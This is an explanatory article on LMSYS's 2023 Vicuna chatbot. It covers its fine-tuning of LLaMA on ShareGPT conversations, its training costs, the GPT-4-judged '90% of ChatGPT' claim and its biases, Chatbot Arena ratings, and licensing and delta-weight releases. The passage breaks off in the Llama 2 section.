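# Vicuna: the 2023 open chatbot from LMSYS, its training, its "90% of ChatGPT" claim and its reception

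## What was Vicuna, and how was it trained?

Vicuna is a chatbot that LMSYS, a group of university researchers led from UC Berkeley, announced on 30 March 2023. The group built it from LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released to researchers five weeks earlier. They trained LLaMA further on about 70,000 conversations that users of OpenAI's ChatGPT had posted online. The first version had 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The blog post announcing it, *Vicuna* (2023), put the training cost at about $300 and the quality of the answers at 90% of ChatGPT's. The team described the test behind the 90% figure as "fun and non-scientific".

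Nine students and three advisors signed the post, from UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI, a university for artificial intelligence in Abu Dhabi. They complained that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had opened to the public in November 2022, was closed. Anyone could talk to it through a website, but OpenAI kept the parameters private and published little about the design or training. Researchers who wanted to alter such a chatbot and measure the effect had no comparable model to work on. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had likewise complained two weeks earlier, in *Alpaca*, that no easily accessible model came close to OpenAI's closed ones.

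### LLaMA and Alpaca

On 24 February 2023, Meta AI released LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, under a noncommercial research licence (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Meta granted access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories.

LLaMA is a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (*LLaMA*, 2023) trained the 13-billion-parameter version on one trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, with smaller shares of computer code, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. That version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times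 its size, on most of their benchmarks.

Despite that knowledge, a base model makes a poor assistant, because its training doesn't distinguish answering a question from continuing the text. A hand-picked example in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a later paper from the LMSYS team (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), shows what the further training was for. After a multiple-choice question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, the user asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B produced three variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

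That further training is called fine-tuning, and it uses a much smaller, chosen dataset. Even a little fine-tuning can improve a model considerably. When Touvron and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their largest model on instructions, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%.

The Stanford group behind Alpaca then showed that a university could afford the procedure. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, gave these as examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and had it write more. This produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500 in OpenAI fees. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre chips and cost under $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

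Taori and colleagues admitted that this test was limited in scale and diversity. Their training data was limited to single requests with single answers, so the model was not trained on follow-ups. The answers were also short, as text-davinci-003's tended to be.

### The conversations

LMSYS built on Alpaca's training code but replaced the data with conversations from ShareGPT, a browser extension that the developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston had released in December 2022. The extension added a button to ChatGPT that turned a conversation into a public web page. According to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022), people used it more than 4,500 times in the first few days, and the most popular pages included a five-paragraph explanation of the meaning of life and a Harry Potter text game.

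The questions came from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes, who often asked follow-up questions, and the answers came from ChatGPT itself, the chatbot the team wanted to match. Because users shared only the conversations they thought worth showing to others, the ShareGPT collection was not a random sample of ChatGPT's traffic and presumably favoured its better or funnier moments.

The team downloaded about 70,000 conversations through ShareGPT's public APIs, the interfaces through which a program can request data, and then prepared them:

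- They converted each page from HTML, the code of web pages, back to markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and blocks of code. A model that trains on markdown learns to lay out its answers in the same way.
- They removed inappropriate and low-quality samples. The cleaning code also dropped duplicates and any conversation that contained the word "OpenAI" or "ChatGPT", probably to keep the new model from introducing itself as ChatGPT. If that was the aim, it only partly worked, since the announcement still lists trouble "accurately identifying itself" among Vicuna's limitations.
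- They cut long conversations into segments that fit the model's context length, the number of tokens it can take in at once. The price of cutting is that a later segment can open in the middle of a discussion whose beginning the model never sees.

Another Berkeley group was doing much the same at the time. AIhub's *Koala* (2023) reports that the group gathered around 60,000 ShareGPT dialogues for its chatbot, Koala, then deleted repeated user queries and anything not in English.

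LMSYS described its dataset of 70,000 conversations as 40 times larger than Alpaca's, which had 52,000 examples. The conversations were much longer than Alpaca's examples, which explains the ratio. Zheng and colleagues counted 370 million tokens in a later, larger collection of 125,000 ShareGPT conversations, against 4.4 million for Alpaca. The average answer was 373 tokens long instead of 65, and the average segment held 2.9 exchanges instead of one. At the same average length, 70,000 conversations would contain about 207 million tokens, or 47 times Alpaca's total, which is close to LMSYS's figure.

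Text of this length exceeded Alpaca's context limit of 512 tokens, or about 380 words. The team raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, the most LLaMA was built to handle.

### What the model learned to predict

Fine-tuning uses the same exercise as the original training. The model sees a text, assigns a probability to each next token, and receives a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct token shrinks. The penalty is called the loss, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it. Vicuna's recipe changed which tokens carry a penalty: LMSYS computed the loss only on the chatbot's side of the conversation. In the notation of Raschka, where R is the set of positions that the chatbot's tokens occupy and |R| is their number, the loss is

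L = −(1/|R|) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t in R.

The training loss is the average, over all tokens in the chatbot's answers, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token based on everything earlier in the conversation. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss, while one to which it gave a small probability adds a lot.

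Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the chatbot answers "Paris". The user then asks "And of Italy?" and the chatbot answers "Rome". The training code joins these messages into a single text. It puts a fixed description of a helpful assistant at the front, labels each speaker, and adds an end marker after each answer so that the model learns when to stop. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the logarithms are natural.

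| Part of the text | Counts in the loss? | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, labels, question about France | No | | |
| "Paris" | Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| End marker | Yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Labels, question about Italy | No | | |
| "Rome" | Yes | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| End marker | Yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The four penalties add up to 2.41, so the loss is 2.41 / 4, or about 0.60. "Rome" contributes more than half of it. If adjusting the parameters raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.25 to 0.50, the loss falls to 0.43.

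Training does not penalize the model for failing to predict the question about Italy, but the model needs that question to predict the answer. "And of Italy?" makes sense only to a reader who remembers that the subject was capitals, so the model has to use the whole exchange up to that point to predict "Rome". Alpaca's single questions could not teach this. Raschka makes the same point about the mathematics of masking, the practitioners' term for excluding the user's tokens from the penalty. Masking removes the penalty for failing to predict the question, but the model still learns how the question bears on the answer. Masking does not save computation, because the model must still process the excluded tokens.

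Without the mask, the model would also have been trained to imitate the users. Judging by the later dataset, where a segment averaged about 1,440 tokens and the chatbot's answers made up about 1,080 of them, the mask excluded roughly a quarter of the text from the training loss.

FastChat, the code repository that LMSYS published alongside the model, lists a fix to the loss computation "for better model quality" in the version of 12 April 2023, so the Vicuna that the public first tried was trained with a flawed version of this calculation. The practice of leaving the user's messages out of the loss has lasted. The fine-tuning library of PyTorch, a widely used software framework for machine learning, does this by default. *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, a post of advice to alignment researchers, calls training on the whole transcript by far the most common mistake its author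 sees.

### Settings and memory

An appendix by Zheng and colleagues gives the fullest list of settings, for the later models, which were trained on 125,000 conversations. The batch size was 128, so the model processed 128 segments before each adjustment of its parameters. The learning rate, which governs the size of an adjustment, was 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifteenth of the peak rate Meta used to train LLaMA-13B. Fine-tuning usually uses a lower rate because large adjustments could damage what the base model has already learned. The model went through the 257,000 segments three times, with about 2,000 adjustments per pass and 6,000 in all.

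The longest of these runs took about two days on eight A100s. The original run used a little over half as many conversations and took one day on the same number of chips, so the two accounts are consistent. The first Vicuna probably used much the same settings as these runs, since LMSYS's *FastChat* documentation describes their settings as similar to Alpaca's, and LMSYS started from Alpaca's code in March.

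Memory was the harder constraint. According to the same documentation, Vicuna-13B needs about 28 gigabytes of GPU memory to run. Training needs several times as much, because it also stores a record of how to adjust each parameter. The team therefore used a PyTorch feature that splits the model and these records across all eight chips. The longer context required still more memory, and LMSYS named two techniques that reduced the demand.

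Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the intermediate results and recalculating the rest when needed, which takes extra computing time. To work out the adjustments, the computer runs the text forward through the model's layers and then goes through them in reverse, using the values that each layer produced on the way forward. Without checkpointing, it normally stores all of these values.

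In the attention step, a language model scores each token in the text against the others. The table of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so making the text four times longer, from 512 to 2,048 tokens, makes the table sixteen times larger. FlashAttention saves memory by working through the table in small blocks and never storing the whole of it. Touvron and colleagues had used a similar method to train LLaMA.

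Vicuna's training ended there, without the reinforcement learning from human feedback that developers of commercial chatbots commonly add. In that stage, people's judgements of a model's answers steer further training. Vicuna could learn whatever ChatGPT had gained from such a stage only from the text of ChatGPT's answers, and within months it was disputed how much ability a model can acquire that way.

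### What the $300 paid for

One day on eight A100 GPUs is 192 GPU-hours, so a $300 bill works out to about $1.56 per GPU-hour, far below the normal price in 2023. The discount came from spot instances, spare machines that a cloud company rents out cheaply but can take back at any moment. An interruption would ordinarily mean restarting the run or having someone on watch. The team used SkyPilot, a tool from UC Berkeley that looks for the cheapest available machines and, when the cloud company reclaims one, moves the job elsewhere and resumes it. SkyPilot's and LMSYS's figures both show the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter model falling from $1,000, or about $5.20 per GPU-hour, to $300. The cost for the smaller 7-billion-parameter model fell from $500 to about $140.

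The announcement sets these sums in a table beside the cost of LLaMA, but gives LLaMA's in GPU-hours and Vicuna's in dollars, which makes the two hard to compare. In common units they look like this:

| Model | Training data | GPU-hours | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 1 trillion tokens | 135,168 | None given |
| Alpaca 7B | 52,000 written examples | 24 | Under $100, plus under $500 for the data |
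| Vicuna-13B | About 70,000 conversations | 192 | About $300 |

The $300 covers only the fine-tuning that turned LLaMA-13B into Vicuna. Training LLaMA-13B itself took about 700 times as much computing, which would have cost Meta about $700,000 at $5.20 per GPU-hour. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the whole LLaMA family used 2,048 A100s for about five months.

The figure also leaves out the cost of the answers in the training data. The Stanford group had to pay OpenAI for every example, so the table in the announcement lists $500 for Alpaca's data. Vicuna's entry has no such item because ShareGPT's users had already obtained the answers from ChatGPT and put them online, and OpenAI had paid to build the system that wrote them. The figure is accurate as the price of the last step, but making a chatbot like Vicuna from nothing would cost more.

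## What did "90% of ChatGPT quality" measure?

The 90% figure compared Vicuna's total score on 80 questions with ChatGPT's. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the announcement, graded both chatbots' answers, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. In a footnote, LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous evaluation. Researchers have since given the name LLM-as-a-judge to this method, in which one large language model grades or compares the answers of others.

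### How the test worked

The team wanted an automatic test partly because the best chatbots answered existing test questions, such as Alpaca's, so well that people struggled to tell the answers apart. LMSYS therefore had GPT-4 write harder questions in eight categories, such as roleplay, coding and maths tasks, and Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of hard-to-measure quantities. The team selected ten questions per category and collected answers from LLaMA, Alpaca, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Vicuna. Later papers call this set the Vicuna benchmark.

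GPT-4 graded two answers at a time, one of them always Vicuna's. The prompt, reprinted in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li et al., 2023), contained the question and the answers of "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2". GPT-4 had to score each answer from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It had to write both scores before explaining them, and because a language model produces text in order, the explanation could not inform the scores. The prompt contained no correct answers to check against, and LMSYS noticed that GPT-4 was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks".

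### From scores to a percentage

The announcement gives the totals for each pairing, out of a possible 800:

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

In the comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna averaged 7.98 points per question and ChatGPT averaged 8.66. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal or better on 36 of the 80 questions (45%) and ChatGPT's answer better on the other 44. So the 90% figure doesn't mean that Vicuna matched ChatGPT on 90% of the questions.

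The table also shows that Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which model's answers were shown beside its own, even though Vicuna answered each question only once. That 66-point spread is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. GPT-4 was evidently grading each answer relative to the one beside it, and it gave Vicuna lower scores when the other model's answers were strong.

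The ratio of two such scores also doesn't show what share of one model's ability the other has. LLaMA, which had no fine-tuning, earned 74% of Vicuna's total while losing to it on more than 90% of the questions. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because 0°C does not mean no heat. If LLaMA's 513 points counted as zero, Vicuna would have 125 points and ChatGPT 180, which would put Vicuna at 69% of ChatGPT's score instead of 92%. That calculation mixes scores from different pairings, so 69% is no more accurate than 92%, but it shows how much the percentage depends on where zero is set.

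The scale also left little room above ChatGPT. A chatbot with a perfect 10 on every question would have reached only 115% of ChatGPT's total. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), a paper on fine-tuning with less memory, repeated the test with GPT-4 as a contestant, and GPT-4 scored 114.5%. In May 2023, human voters preferred GPT-4 to ChatGPT's model in 79% of the matches that did not end in a tie.

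### The order of the answers

Wang and colleagues ran the 80 questions twice, with the two answers swapped the second time. A reliable judge would give the same verdict both times. They tried both GPT-4 and ChatGPT as the judge:

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
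| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90% | 42 of 80 |

Preferring an answer because of its place in the prompt is called position bias. GPT-4 tended to prefer the first answer and ChatGPT the second, despite instructions to ignore the order. The paper's best-known result, that Vicuna could beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions, comes from the runs with ChatGPT as judge, so it is weak evidence about the test LMSYS ran, which used GPT-4. The effect was smaller with GPT-4 but could still decide which model won.

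The order of the answers mattered most when their scores were close. GPT-4's verdicts were fairly stable when its two scores differed by three points or more, and unstable when they differed by one or less. That is why swapping the order hardly affected the comparison with Alpaca. Vicuna and ChatGPT were on average 0.69 points apart, so many of their individual comparisons were probably unstable.

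The order bias probably hurt Vicuna in the original test. According to *Orca* (2023), a paper on a later chatbot trained on GPT-4's explanations, LMSYS's setup put the reference model first, in this case ChatGPT. This fits the rerun by Dettmers and colleagues, in which Vicuna scored 91.2% of ChatGPT's total with ChatGPT first, close to LMSYS's 92%, and 98.7% with Vicuna first. The mean was 94.9%, plus or minus 4.5 points. Their table lists identical figures for another model, Open Assistant, perhaps through a copying error, so the exact values may be unreliable. Still, the order does not seem to have inflated LMSYS's 90% figure, and averaging both orders would have produced a higher number.

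### Did people agree with GPT-4?

For the order-swapping study, three of its authors also judged all 80 pairs, with the answers in random order, and took the majority verdict as the standard. GPT-4, used as LMSYS had used it, matched that majority on 52.7% of the questions. The average annotator matched it on 71.7%, which is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts (win, tie or loss) would match about a third of the time. GPT-4's match rose to 62.5% when the researchers had it explain before scoring and averaged several runs in both orders.

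LMSYS's own follow-up, which Zheng and colleagues published in June 2023, was more encouraging. They recruited 58 judges, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers of six models. GPT-4 agreed with the judges 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. With those included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans.

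The pairings also explain part of the gap from the 52.7% figure. Many of the LMSYS pairs were unevenly matched, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA, and any competent judge gets those right. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Vicuna and ChatGPT were one of the closer pairs, so the 85% figure overstates how reliable GPT-4's verdict on them was.

The follow-up also tested whether padding an answer raises its rating, a reasonable concern because the prompt rewards detail. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, rated the padded version higher 21 times, but GPT-4 did so only twice. Crude padding is therefore unlikely to explain Vicuna's score.

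Maths was a more serious weakness. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct answer is $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the parts as $100, $90 and $90, then added them up to $295 and judged the second chatbot right. When asked the same question without the two answers, it got $280. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Having it solve the problem first, within the same reply, cut the errors to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, then giving it that solution as a reference, cut them to 3. The March test used neither safeguard.

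### Harder questions

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-bench, a new set of 80 questions, by hand, and gave each question a follow-up. GPT-4 grades every answer on its own, from 1 to 10, so the score no longer depends on a comparison with another model's answer. They tested the later version of Vicuna, which was trained on the larger collection of conversations.

| Model | MT-bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
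| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | 47.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 52.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 86.4 |

Vicuna's 6.39 on MT-bench is 80% of GPT-3.5's score, and its 52.1 on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, is 74%. Like the original 90%, these ratios measure from zero, which is a misleading baseline. Guessing among MMLU's four options would earn about 25, and Vicuna's margin above that was 60% of GPT-3.5's. On both tests, the gap between the two models was wider than the announcement had suggested. Fine-tuning had closed most of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 on MT-bench, but less than a quarter of it on MMLU.

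The follow-up questions account for some of the difference, because the March test graded a single answer to each question. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), Vicuna-13B's average score falls from 6.81 on the opening questions to 5.96 on the follow-ups, while GPT-3.5's falls only from 8.08 to 7.81.

The subject mattered more. Zheng and colleagues also calculated how often each model beat the others in the comparison, by category:

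| Category | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 63.8% | 18.0% | 45.8 |
| Roleplay | 60.6% | 39.2% | 21.4 |
| Extraction of facts from a text | 48.8% | 29.2% | 19.6 |
| Coding | 55.0% | 36.9% | 18.1 |
| Reasoning | 32.6% | 20.1% | 12.5 |
| Writing | 50.9% | 39.7% | 11.2 |
| Humanities | 53.8% | 47.5% | 6.3 |
| Science and technology | 52.8% | 47.0% | 5.8 |

Vicuna came close to GPT-3.5 at explaining known subjects but fell far behind at calculation. In the March test, coding and maths together made up only one of the eight categories, and GPT-4 was a poor judge of the answers in it. A test with more coding and maths questions and better marking would have given Vicuna a lower score.

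### What voters preferred

LMSYS also collected human votes. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a website that they opened in late April 2023. A visitor types any question, two anonymous chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals their names. LMSYS turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the lower-rated player wins:

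expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Vicuna topped the first list with 1169 points, but it included only open models. GPT-3.5 was added the following week. The ratings below come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), its *Week 4* update (2023) and the June leaderboard.

| Votes up to | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | Gap | Vicuna's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
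| 8 May 2023 | 1155 | 1083 | 72 | 40% |
| 22 May 2023 | 1143 | 1054 | 89 | 37% |
| 19 June 2023 | 1130 | 1061 | 69 | 40% |

On the 22 May ratings, a visitor choosing between the two would have picked Vicuna about 37% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(89/400))). This prediction is approximate. The same formula gave Vicuna a 25% chance against GPT-4 in early May, when it won 18% of the untied matches.

That is a respectable result for a model that cost $300 to fine-tune, but the voting had flaws too. LMSYS warned that visitors rarely asked hard questions, and that most people cannot tell which answer to a specialist question is better. Voters also penalized refusals more than subtle mistakes. These tendencies probably helped Vicuna, which was fluent but weak at maths.

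The choice of questions could change the winner even when the judge stayed the same. Dettmers and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the better of two answers in matches among eight models, then calculated Elo ratings from its choices. On LMSYS's 80 questions, Vicuna came out slightly ahead of ChatGPT, 974 to 966. On 953 messages from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, it trailed 936 to 1015, which gives an expected win rate of 39%, in line with the Arena. Paid human raters who saw the 80 questions preferred Vicuna by a wider margin than GPT-4 did, 984 to 916. So Vicuna did well partly because those 80 questions suited it, not only because GPT-4 was the judge.

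### LLM judges since then

Model judges have improved a great deal on questions with a right answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons labelled for correctness, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 96% of the time, against 67% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On MT-bench, where the standard is human preference, the best judges agreed with people about 85% of the time, the same as GPT-4 in 2023.

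Norman and colleagues argue that the 85% sounds better than it is. They use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. They report that 85% agreement on MT-bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. With two possible verdicts and chance agreement of one half, correcting for chance would only lower 85% to 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement is 66%, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third.

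Position bias now depends heavily on which model is the judge. In the same study, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, 8.3 with GPT-5.4 and 19.2 with the small Qwen 3 8B. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results may differ in ordinary use. Judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results remains a simple precaution.

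Vicuna's announcement reported both total scores and a count of head-to-head results, and the two methods can disagree about the same pair of answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that they disagreed in 23% of cases when the judge was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024.

Model judges are least reliable on work that experts themselves find hard to assess. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had already rated. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human expert.

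## What did LMSYS release, and who was allowed to use it?

LMSYS released Vicuna's code, a public demo and the model's weights (its trained parameters), but not the conversations used to train it. Anyone could use the code, even commercially. The model was limited to non-commercial research until August 2023, when LMSYS rebuilt it on Llama 2, which Meta let most companies use. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT's answers to build competing models, which left some doubt about the permitted uses of every version.

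### The code and the demo

The FastChat repository contained the code for training, evaluating and serving Vicuna. LMSYS published the code under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the licence notices.

Serving means running a model for many users at once. A web page takes a user's message, and a program called the controller passes it to one of several machines running the model, which generates the answer. The controller could keep working if one of these machines shut down, so LMSYS could run the demo on the same cheap, interruptible cloud machines it had used for training.

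LMSYS later gave FastChat an interface in the same format as OpenAI's, so developers could switch an existing program from ChatGPT to a model on their own computer. It also added an option to store each parameter in 8 bits, which roughly halves the memory needed and makes the answers slightly worse. With this option, Vicuna-13B fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, such as an Nvidia RTX 4080.

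The demo let people try Vicuna in a browser. LMSYS called the demo a research preview for non-commercial use and warned that it had not optimized the model enough to guarantee safety, so it used OpenAI's moderation tool to block inappropriate messages from visitors. The filter ran only on the website and did not affect people who downloaded the weights and ran Vicuna themselves.

### Delta weights

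LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March 2023. Its table of versions gives the same date for the first weights, v0, but in early copies of the announcement the team wrote only that the weights would follow. LMSYS created the download page, *vicuna-13b-delta-v0* (2023), on 3 April on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The 7-billion-parameter version followed on 6 April.

These files did not contain a working model. They contained delta weights, the difference between Vicuna's parameters and LLaMA's:

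D = Vicuna − LLaMA

A user who already had LLaMA could recover Vicuna by adding the difference back:

Vicuna = LLaMA + D

Suppose one parameter is 0.0213 in LLaMA and 0.0198 in Vicuna. LMSYS publishes the difference, −0.0015. A user with LLaMA can add this to 0.0213 to get 0.0198, but the difference is useless without the LLaMA value.

The script that LMSYS supplied repeats this sum for all 13 billion parameters. The delta has one number for each parameter, so it is as large as the model, at about 26 gigabytes. The script needs about 60 gigabytes of ordinary computer memory, mainly because it loads both LLaMA and the delta, which together take up 52. The 7-billion-parameter version needs about 30 gigabytes. For computers with less memory, LMSYS offered an option that splits the files and uses the disk as temporary storage, which keeps the requirement below 16 gigabytes.

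LMSYS released Vicuna as a delta to comply with LLaMA's licence. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed people to copy, modify and distribute the model only for non-commercial research, and licensees could not pass that permission on. If LMSYS had posted the complete Vicuna, people whom Meta had never approved would have received a working model made from LLaMA. With the delta, each user still had to get LLaMA from Meta and accept its terms.

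By then, however, people could get LLaMA without asking Meta. In early March, as CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. LMSYS's script worked on leaked copies as well as approved ones. By 7 April, a Hugging Face user called anon8231489123 had also posted a complete Vicuna-13B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so people could skip the conversion. Releasing delta weights probably helped LMSYS respect the licence but did little to limit who could run Vicuna.

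In June 2023, U.S. senators wrote to Meta about the leak, asking how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and how it would respond to the model's "unrestrained availability" (U.S. Senate, *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter*, 2023).

### Later versions

LMSYS published four main versions in about four months:

| Version | Date in LMSYS's table | Base model | Parameters | Weights | Training conversations |
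|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 30 March 2023 | LLaMA | 7 and 13 billion | Delta | 70,000 |
| v1.1 | 12 April 2023 | LLaMA | 7 and 13 billion | Delta | 70,000 |
| v1.3 | 22 June 2023 | LLaMA | 7, 13 and 33 billion | Complete | 125,000 or 140,000 |
| v1.5 | 1 August 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 and 13 billion | Complete | 125,000 |

Besides correcting the training loss, v1.1 changed how the model marks the end of an answer. In v0, three hash signs separated one speaker's turn from the next, and the software stopped generating text when they appeared. Markdown uses the same three signs for a heading, so a heading could cut an answer short. LMSYS replaced them with an end-of-text token, which has no other use.

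With v1.3, LMSYS roughly doubled the training data and began to publish complete weights instead of deltas. It gave no reason for the switch, but LLaMA had by then been circulating freely for more than three months. The non-commercial terms still applied.

LMSYS has given different figures for the size of the larger dataset. Its model card for v1.3 lists about 140,000 conversations, while Zheng and colleagues and the card for v1.5 list 125,000. The version table lists 370 million tokens for both releases, so they probably used the same dataset. The higher figure may be a count from before cleaning, or twice the original 70,000.

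The move to Llama 2 doubled the context length to 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. LMSYS also released variants of v1.5 that used a method called linear scaling to handle 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words.

The method changes how the model keeps track of word order. Llama 2 rotates the numbers that represent each token by angles proportional to its position in the text. When the attention step compares two tokens, the difference between their angles indicates how far apart they are. The model learned this from texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and it handles longer distances badly because it has never seen them. Linear scaling squeezes the longer text into the familiar range by dividing every position by four:

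scaled position = position × 4,096 / 16,384 = position / 4

Scaling moves token 10,000 to position 2,500 and token 16,384 to position 4,096. The drawback is that neighbouring tokens are only a quarter of a position apart, a finer spacing than the model was trained on. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the model with the scaled positions to help it adapt.

### What licence did Vicuna have?

LMSYS labelled Vicuna's licence inconsistently. A copy of an early version of the *Vicuna Model Card*, the description that accompanies the download, gives the licence of v1.1 as Apache 2.0, which would allow commercial use. Another version has no licence line, and a later one lists "Non-commercial license". That later version links to a paper from June 2023, so it dates from that month at the earliest.

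The Apache label was probably a mistake, perhaps carried over from the code. LMSYS could not let companies use a model built on LLaMA, because Meta's licence ruled out commercial use and sublicensing. A company that relied on the early card would still have needed Meta's permission. *Don't Be Lazy* (Hummel and Talcott, 2023), a law firm's advice to businesses, described Vicuna as available for non-commercial uses and warned that breaking a model's terms could lead to legal liability.

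### OpenAI's terms and the people who shared their chats

Meta's licence covered the base model, but the training data raised separate questions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), dated 14 March, gave users whatever rights OpenAI had in ChatGPT's answers. Users could publish or sell the answers if they followed the other terms, which banned using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Hummel and Talcott quoted the permission but left out the ban, which made the terms look more generous than they were.

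It is unclear whether the ban covered Vicuna. LMSYS had taken the answers from ShareGPT, not from OpenAI. In the *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, which accompanies a public copy of ShareGPT conversations, the uploader argues that OpenAI's terms do not apply to people who use the dataset, because they are not accessing OpenAI's service. The argument has some merit, since a contract normally binds only those who agree to it.

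The argument is weaker for LMSYS, which used OpenAI's services to grade Vicuna and filter the demo, and so had presumably accepted the terms. The ban also refers to output in general, not just answers the user requested. But LMSYS could have argued that a free research model did not compete with OpenAI, since the clause does not define competition. The team evidently thought the terms were relevant, because it listed them among the conditions for using the demo and asked readers to report any potential violation.

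OpenAI has kept the rule. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January, still forbid using output to develop competing models.

The people who had shared their conversations also had an interest in how those conversations were used. They had chosen to put them on public web pages, but that did not amount to agreeing to their use as training data. The uploader of the public copy reasoned that it should contain little or no personal information because ChatGPT warned users not to enter any, but people often ignore such warnings.

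The uploader also marked the copy as free of all rights, arguing that nobody can copyright a model's output in the United States. Even if that is correct, the conversations include messages that people wrote, and the uploader could not waive those people's rights.

LMSYS later collected conversations with clearer permission. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* contains one million conversations that visitors to the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena had with 25 models between April and August 2023. The visitors consented through the website's terms of use.

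### What changed with Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and LMSYS published Vicuna v1.5 two weeks later under Llama 2's licence. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) no longer limited use to non-commercial research. A company could build a product on the model, modify it and distribute the result, as long as it passed on a copy of the licence.

Some limits remained:

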